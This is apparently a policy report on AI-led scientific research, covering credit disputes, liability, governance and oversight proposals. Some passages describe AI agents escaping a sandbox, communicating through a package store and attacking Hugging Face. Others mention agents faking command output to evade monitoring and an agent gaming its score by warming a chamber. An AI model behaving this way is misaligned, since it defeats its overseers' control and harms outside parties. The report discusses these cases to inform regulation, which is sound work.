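Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its molecular biologists had no access to them. Mestre admits he cannot show otherwise. In *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, a CNN story carried by Scripps News, he says he thinks it more plausible that Anthropic's scientists knew more beforehand, and steered the search more, than the word "autonomous" suggests.

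Mestre's claim to have been first is well supported. Reporters reviewed his messages and figures, and Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said he and Mestre had been discussing these systems for years. There is much less evidence about how Claude found the systems. The agents started with five example enzymes, but Anthropic did not publish its exact prompts. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas, noted that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. They could have used their expertise to steer the agents, but their presence on the team doesn't prove that they did.

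Anthropic could answer much of this by releasing the prompts and the full logs. It could also repeat the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre shared his work. If that model found the repeats, his drafts were not necessary, but a failure would be ambiguous because older models are also weaker.

Scientists usually credit whoever publishes first, which favours Anthropic here. But in 2023 a company that Mestre had advised filed for a patent covering the enzymes, with him as a co-inventor. Patent applications normally become public after 18 months, so part of the work may have been available before Claude's search, though an application about an enzyme does not necessarily describe the repeats next to its gene. It would be fairest for Anthropic's paper to credit the Copenhagen group's earlier work, whatever the logs show.

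Publicity and patent law give a company opposite incentives when it describes an AI's role in a discovery. Anthropic gains attention by saying that Claude made the discovery with little help. But if it later wanted an American patent on a gene-editing method based on ART, it would have to name a person who conceived the method, and a competitor's lawyers could use the announcement to dispute that claim.

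### What a scientist gives away in a chat

Mestre's complaint came about two weeks after the similar one over OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution. Exame's *A IA pode superar a ciência?* (2026) reports that Buckmaster posted work on the problem on 7 September, after about a year of research with Alpöge, and that OpenAI announced its solution the next day. OpenAI said an internal investigation had found that Buckmaster's prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced its system, even through training. That finding covers only a small part of the pair's research period, but the company also said that its researchers and agents had no access to the pair's work before it became public.

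A scientist who shares an unpublished idea with a company's model relies on the company not to train a later model on the conversation, not to let employees read it, and to protect it from hackers. Research POP's *Could your chatbot reveal a research direction to a scientific rival?* (2026) summarises a report in *Science* on how much researchers can know about what happens to their information once it enters an outside service. They can read the service's terms but cannot inspect the training data.

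Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) analyses 207,000 research sessions to learn how scientists use Claude. Studying sessions for that purpose is different from training on them or passing them to the company's biologists. But the number suggests how much unfinished science passes through one company that now also does its own research. Unlike a microscope maker, that company can see its customers' work and may compete with them to publish.

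The Information's *Why Biotech and Banks Fear Handing Anthropic Their Data* reports that AI developers need more data from industries such as biotechnology and finance, but many firms are reluctant to trust them with it. A careless employee could also weaken a company's claim to a trade secret by pasting it into a service whose terms allow training on user input, because a court might doubt that the company had taken reasonable steps to protect the secret.

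The battery maker could get a contract that forbids training on its data and limits who can read it, or file a patent application before entering the recipe into anyone's model. It could also run an openly available model on its own computers, though that model may be weaker. Mestre is moving his work to open-source models. None of these steps would protect a group from a system that reaches the same result independently. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Resolution, thinks scientists are more likely to be beaten to a result this way.

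### Why a machine cannot be an author

Authors get credit for their work, but they also have to answer for it. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors tells journals not to list chatbots as authors because chatbots cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. If someone finds invented data, the journal needs a person who can explain it and face the consequences.

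Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, extends the argument to agents that do research independently. An agent may contribute more than some human authors, but nobody can hold it morally responsible, so he would deny it both authorship and the title of "scientist". He argues that scientists who use such agents have a duty to oversee them carefully, disclose accurately what the agents contributed, and answer questions from other scientists and the public.

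The third duty is the hardest to meet when the work is enormous. Alpöge, for example, had not mastered much of the mathematics around his proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, and a strict reading of the duty might have kept him from publishing. A more sensible reading is that he had to say what he didn't understand and give others a way to check it, which the Lean code did. A biologist who has no proof checker must understand more of the work.

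### Developer, supplier or user?

When delegated research injures someone, several companies may share the blame. Suppose an AI company trains a language model, a software firm builds a research system around it, and the battery maker uses that system to choose an electrolyte. The system misreads a data sheet's safe limit of 60 degrees as 80. The battery maker sells the cells, and some catch fire, causing $10 million in damage.

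The injured customers will probably seek compensation from the battery maker first, because it sold the product. The company cannot avoid liability by blaming the software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about fares. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, an argument the tribunal called remarkable.

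The battery maker may then try to recover money from the software firm, which may in turn seek money from the AI company. Whether either claim succeeds depends on what each company promised and whether each took reasonable care. The battery maker has a good case if the software firm advertised reliable reading of data sheets but never tested it, and a poor one if the instructions told users to check every safety limit and nobody did. Contracts often cap what a supplier owes. If the cap were one year's fees, say $240,000, the battery maker would bear at least $9.76 million of the loss even if it won.

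A cap like that gives the supplier much less reason than the user to check for mistakes. That is reasonable when the user could easily spot the mistake, but not when a fault in the model affects hundreds of customers and only the developer is well placed to find it. A 2024 European Union directive moves some of the risk to producers. For products sold from 9 December 2026, it treats software, including AI, as a product and lets injured people claim for a defect without proving that the maker was careless. They must still show a defect and a link to their injury, although courts can order the maker to disclose evidence and can sometimes presume the link. A company whose loss is purely financial generally has to rely on its contract, as the Australian government did with Deloitte.

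### Why the ministry has to explain itself

After a mistake, a public body usually owes people an explanation as well as compensation. In many countries, officials must explain decisions that affect someone's income, job or freedom, although how fully depends on the law and the stakes. The person affected needs the reasons to decide whether to appeal, and a court needs them to judge whether the decision was lawful. Parliament gave the official the power to decide, and the official keeps that power when using a rented system.

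If a ministry stops a woman's benefit because an automated analyst gave her a fraud score of 0.83, the score is not a useful reason because she has no way to dispute it. If the ministry tells her that she failed to declare £900 of income in March, she can reply that the £900 was a loan from her sister and send the bank statement.

Trade secrecy can make such an explanation impossible. The school district in Houston, Texas, used a private company's secret algorithm to score its teachers and could dismiss those who scored badly. Teachers could not recalculate their scores to check for errors. In 2017 a federal judge allowed their claim of unfair procedure to go forward, and the district later settled. The algorithm was much simpler than a language model, but the same objection applies to any system whose supplier will not let outsiders examine it.

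A language model creates a further problem because it can write a fluent reason for almost any decision. If an official asks it to justify the fraud score, it may mention the £900 even if the score depended mainly on her postcode. The ministry should therefore use the system only to find evidence, and have an official examine that evidence and decide based on it. This is slower, but the ministry probably should not stop a payment if it cannot explain why.

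### Who gets the gains

A research team needs computing power before it has any results to own. In Epoch AI's tests, GPT-6 Astra cost about $44,000 per Erdős problem solved, including failed attempts. A company can spend that on a speculative attempt, but a mathematician with a $5,000 grant would probably run out of money before solving one. King warns that AI scientists could "concentrate scientific power", and unequal budgets are one way that could happen.

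The Genesis Mission could reduce this inequality within the United States. Its director, Gil, says it aims to provide enough computing that scientists "should only be limited by their imagination" and their ability to do the work. But the Department of Energy turned down most proposals, which means budgets still limit many scientists.

Teams that win typically keep their inventions, while the government gets the right to use them, according to MeriTalk. Publicly funded research in the United States has usually worked in a similar way since 1980. If a university and the battery maker found a cold-weather electrolyte together, they could patent it and charge other manufacturers. The army could probably have batteries made for its own radios without paying a royalty, but drivers, whose taxes helped fund the research, would pay for the patent in the price of their cars.

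Ownership gives the team a reason to turn a recipe into a product, which can cost far more than the grant. Without it, the team might never develop the electrolyte beyond a report. But the government could reasonably ask for more in return for its computers and data, starting with publication of the failed recipes. This would be a small burden for the team, and other laboratories could avoid testing the same recipes.

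## What rules govern delegated research, and what do they miss?

Patent and liability law mostly apply once a research system has produced something. A newer group of laws applies earlier, while a company is still building or using the system. Their triggers include a model's capability, its release, and its use inside the company that built it. The research itself triggers hardly any rules, so an institution can often delegate dangerous research to a small or rented model without telling anyone.

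| Trigger | Main rule | Who must act | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model's capability | EU AI Act | Suppliers of the most capable general-purpose models | European Commission | 3% of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| A model's release | California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| Use inside the developer | SB 53 | The same developers, if their revenue exceeds $500 million | Office of Emergency Services and attorney general | $1 million per violation |
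| The research activity | No general AI law, only older rules for particular hazards and voluntary checks | Varies | Often the supplier or laboratory | Varies |

### Large models and their release

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that supplies a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly those with the most advanced capabilities. Their developers must test them, reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so that companies know in advance whether they qualify. The Commission has had the power to fine developers since August 2026. The maximum fine for a company with $20 billion in sales would be $600 million.

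California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) applies to models that use at least ten times as much computing, 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A developer that releases such a model must publish a report on its intended uses and restrictions. If the developer has more than $500 million in annual revenue, it must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage, for example because the model helped someone make a weapon or escaped its developer's control.

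SB 53's penalty clause covers only the larger developers. A start-up that trained a model of this size would have to publish a report, but the law sets no fine if it doesn't.

*California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, contrasts California's public reports with the EU's disclosures to regulators. A regulator can see trade secrets that a company would redact from a public report, but publication lets researchers and rivals look for mistakes.

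*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the thinking behind SB 53. Companies have most of the expertise, so they choose their own precautions, and the state checks what they claim. Lawmakers risk locking in useless rules if they act early and acting too late if they wait, so the law is partly a way to collect evidence for better rules.

New York and Illinois have followed California. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. It sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 adds audits. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

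The federal government has chosen a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes the companies' executives as endorsing self-regulation over government oversight. The accord has no legal force, so a company that ignored it would risk only damaging its reputation and displeasing the president.

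### Models used inside the company

A rule that applies only once a model is released can miss months of internal use. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal analysis from the safety organisation Apollo Research, reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did.

SB 53 partly closes this gap. A large developer must explain in its framework how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model will evade oversight. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of this risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

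The incident rules are narrow. Loss of control over a model counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or injury. If a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, that counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly increases catastrophic risk.

The July break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage. The deception clause arguably applied because some agents experimented with false command output, but OpenAI could answer that small trials did not increase the risk of a catastrophe. Hundreds of agents can therefore attack another company without clearly triggering the 15-day duty to report. Ziosi likewise thinks California still has to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

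Whether the EU Act covers internal use at all is unsettled. Pistillo thinks it often does, because the Act applies to companies that put an AI system into service, which it defines to include supplying the system "for own use in the Union". The opposing argument is that the duties for general-purpose models begin when a company places a model on the market. Pistillo replies that, under one of the Act's recitals (explanatory notes that help courts interpret it), a model counts as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. But the same recital exempts some purely internal processes.

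Whether the Act applies also depends on location. If engineers in San Francisco use an internal agent to train the next model, that use is outside the Union, but the Act might still apply if European staff use the agent or its output. If the company later releases a model in Europe, its duties cover that model's whole life, including development. It is unclear whether the Act covers a model that the company never releases but uses to help build the models it offers to customers.

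### The exemption for scientific research

AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024) contains two exclusions for research. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models built and used for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development work on an AI system before it is put into service or on the market, but does not exclude tests in real-world conditions.

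The words "sole purpose" limit the exemption in Article 2(6) to systems built only for scientific research, such as a program that a university developed to study protein folding. The exemption would not cover a general model that customers also use to write emails, even when a biologist uses it for research. A recital reproduced by AI Act Explorer confirms that any other AI system used for research remains subject to the Act.

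The Act does not define "scientific". Pistillo borrows a distinction from the EU's chemicals law. That law counts work as scientific research if it is done in controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, and it puts work on scaling up a product in a separate category. By analogy, training a small, deliberately flawed model to study how it fails would be scientific, while using agents to make a company's chips run its models faster would not.

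This reading seems sensible, but size is a poor guide to whether research is scientific, since the Large Hadron Collider is enormous and makes no product. Purpose is also hard to determine, because an agent might discover a new learning method in a purely theoretical project and the agent's developer might base its next commercial model on that method.

### Company thresholds and safety cases

AI companies have also set thresholds for AI R&D automation, and they are supposed to strengthen safeguards when a model crosses one. In 2025, one of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Google DeepMind had one for a model that could replace any team at Google working on AI capabilities, at about the same cost.

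Such thresholds can miss a large speedup in research, because agents might cause one by doing 90% of an entry-level job without fully automating it. Companies also decide for themselves whether they have crossed a threshold and what to do if they have.

Developers can also change their promises. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is the problem in the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, where teams are less careful when a rival is close. SB 53 lets the state fine a large developer that breaks its own framework, but the developer may weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

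In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers prepare a safety case before a frontier training run. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Operators of British nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have written them for decades.

The main claim in a safety case for OpenAI's hacking test might have been that no agent could attack an outside computer. That claim would have depended on three others: that the sandbox had no route to the internet, that agents could not use the package store to communicate, and that staff would stop the run after an alert. By the end of June, all three had proved false. If there had been a written safety case and someone had been assigned to update it, the staff who rebuilt the package store in July would have seen that their argument no longer held.

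A safety case for a training run is harder to write because the model does not exist yet, so the evidence has to come from smaller models and tests of containment. The company also writes the argument and may leave out unfavorable results, so a safety case is much more useful if an outsider can reject it.

### What three users have to disclose

| User | Must disclose under these AI laws | Can keep to itself |
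|---|---|---|
| Drug company with a closed research system | Usually nothing | Dangerous molecules that its system designs |
| EU ministry using a system for policy analysis | That AI wrote a published text, unless a person reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility | Which evidence the system left out |
| AI laboratory automating its own research | Its framework, and confidential summaries of any assessments of internal risk | How much of the research agents do, and how little of it people check |

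SB 53 does not apply to the drug company unless the company trains a frontier model, though its revenue may be far more than $500 million. In Europe, a system built only to look for drugs might fall under the scientific exemption. That is debatable because the company wants a product, but it would matter little, since drug discovery is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Drug regulators will examine a medicine before anyone tests it on people, but they do not ask for the molecules the company rejected. The researchers whose program designed 40,000 potentially toxic molecules chose to publish what they had done, but these AI laws would let another company do the same without telling anyone.

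The ministry's duties depend on what it does with the analysis. If it uses the system to help decide who gets a benefit, that use is high-risk under the Act, and the ministry will have to tell the people affected. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties until December 2027. If the ministry uses the same system to recommend cutting the benefit for everyone, the high-risk rules do not apply, although the decision affects far more people. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for national security.

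The AI laboratory has the most duties, but they concern risk assessments rather than the research. A code of practice that accompanies the EU AI Act comes closer to covering the research itself. According to Pistillo, it lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. Companies that sign the code agree to describe how they have used a model to develop or evaluate other models, and how they plan to improve the model over the next six months, including with other AI systems. Signing is voluntary, and it is unclear whether the code covers a model used only inside the company.

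### Would the proposals close the gaps?

In a 28 September paper, Chan and colleagues suggested that governments consider making companies report how much of their AI research they have automated. This would take little extra work, since OpenAI and Anthropic already measure it, but they measure it differently. OpenAI counts days of agent work, while Anthropic estimates the share of work that Claude leads. A regulator would have to choose one definition, or each company would pick the one that made it look better.

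Publishing the figures could also do harm, because in the racing model, teams that know each other's capabilities take more risks. Confidential reports to a regulator, as in SB 53, would avoid some of this harm while still warning the government, but they would not address the cases of the drug company or the ministry.

Outside evaluators embedded in a company would see problems as they happen. In September, Anthropic committed to embedding such evaluators, and OpenAI said it would match the commitment. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that an order California's governor signed that month also includes the possibility of placing verifiers at frontier companies. Someone with access to OpenAI's alerts in June might have connected the message board with the escapes. METR's investigators arrived after the attack and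 had only six days.

Evaluators need independence as well as access. Another new California law bars auditors from checking their own earlier work or assigning someone who was responsible for the same matter at the company within the past 12 months. But California's new laws on AI auditors do not require an AI company to hire an auditor, though an audit may reduce its liability. Experts are also scarce. One person who worked on *Trust but Verify* is now at Anthropic, another is at OpenAI, and a third is at the California office that receives the companies' reports.

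Requiring approval before physical experiments would address a gap that the other measures leave open. A customer can design an experiment on a laptop in one country and have robots carry it out in another, and Ferreira da Silva and colleagues report that screening between the digital design and the physical experiment is still largely voluntary. They cite a proposal for commercial laboratories to check who their customers are and form a security group, as many DNA suppliers have done.

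Requiring a person to approve every experiment would remove much of the benefit of automation. If a self-driving laboratory runs 200 experiments a day and each approval takes five minutes, approvals take nearly 17 hours a day. If the laboratory instead approves a range of materials and temperatures in advance, and only 2% of experiments fall outside it, a person reviews four a day in 20 minutes. Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, want explicit limits of this kind, with audit trails and human checkpoints, because they consider loose instructions in ordinary language an inadequate safeguard. The equipment should therefore enforce the limits, as the battery maker's cut-off switch does.

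Mandatory provenance records would help with all three users, though mostly after something has gone wrong. Mo acknowledges that the records cost money and raise privacy problems. Privacy is probably a bigger problem than storage. A system that produces 50 gigabytes of logs a day would fill about 18 terabytes in a year, which costs a few hundred dollars a month to keep. But a ministry's logs might contain thousands of people's bank statements, and a drug company's would document all its failures. The law could require institutions to keep the records for several years and show them only to an investigator, but someone would still need a reason to investigate.

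Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the September paper, has proposed changing the system instead of supervising it. His "Scientist AI" would generate theories that explain the available data and use them to answer questions with probabilities. The battery maker could ask how likely a recipe was to work in the cold, and an engineer would decide whether to test it. The system would take no actions and have no goals, including a high score, so it would have no reason to warm the chamber.

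But another program could repeatedly ask it which action would most improve the score and carry out each answer, and the two together would be an agent. A poisoner could also learn a lot from accurate predictions. Bengio also suggests using such a system as a guard that estimates the chance that another agent's action will do harm and blocks the action if the chance is too high. The threshold would have to be very low. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and each has a 0.5% chance of doing harm, a guard that blocks only actions above 1% would let them all through, and about 50 a day would do harm.

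Scientist AI also has to compete with agents that can run their own experiments. A laboratory that aims to remove people from its research will not want to put them back at every step unless a law or a customer requires it.

### Would heavier rules do more harm than good?

If a new drug would save 10,000 people a year, a rule that delays it by three months leads to about 2,500 deaths that the drug would have prevented. This is a strong argument against requiring a licence before any research system can start work. It is a much weaker argument against requiring automatic records or confidential reports, which a company can produce while the work continues.

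Jimenez and colleagues add that good rules can speed up the use of a technology. Driving licences and traffic codes made cars usable on crowded roads, and drug regulation gives patients a reason to trust a new medicine. These examples are fair, but they include only rules that survived, and a bad rule for AI research could last just as long. That is a reason to start with rules that produce evidence.

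Competition between countries is a stronger argument against pauses than against disclosure. If the United States stopped large training runs and China did not, China might take the lead. A quarterly report to an American regulator would give China little advantage, unless it leaked. Evaluators with access to a company's models would be a more serious security risk, and governments would have to vet them.

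Weak enforcement may be the most immediate problem. Suppose a company could gain $50 million by skipping a risk assessment and releasing a model a month early. A single $1 million fine from California would leave it $49 million ahead, even if it were certain to be caught. The EU could fine a company with $20 billion in sales up to $600 million, which would outweigh the gain if the company saw more than about an 8% chance of having to pay the full amount.

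California may go further. On 18 November it published recommendations for new legislation, including safety standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). Ziosi also wants the state to prepare for fully automated AI research. But federal law can override SB 53, so Congress could undo much of this work.

Until outside inspectors have regular access, regulators will depend heavily on employees to tell them what a company has left out. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments to SB 53 that narrowed who qualifies for protection. The law's special protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who prepares training data could still use California's general whistleblower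 law to report that her employer had broken SB 53, but she might have no protection if she warned that a legal experiment was about to go badly wrong.
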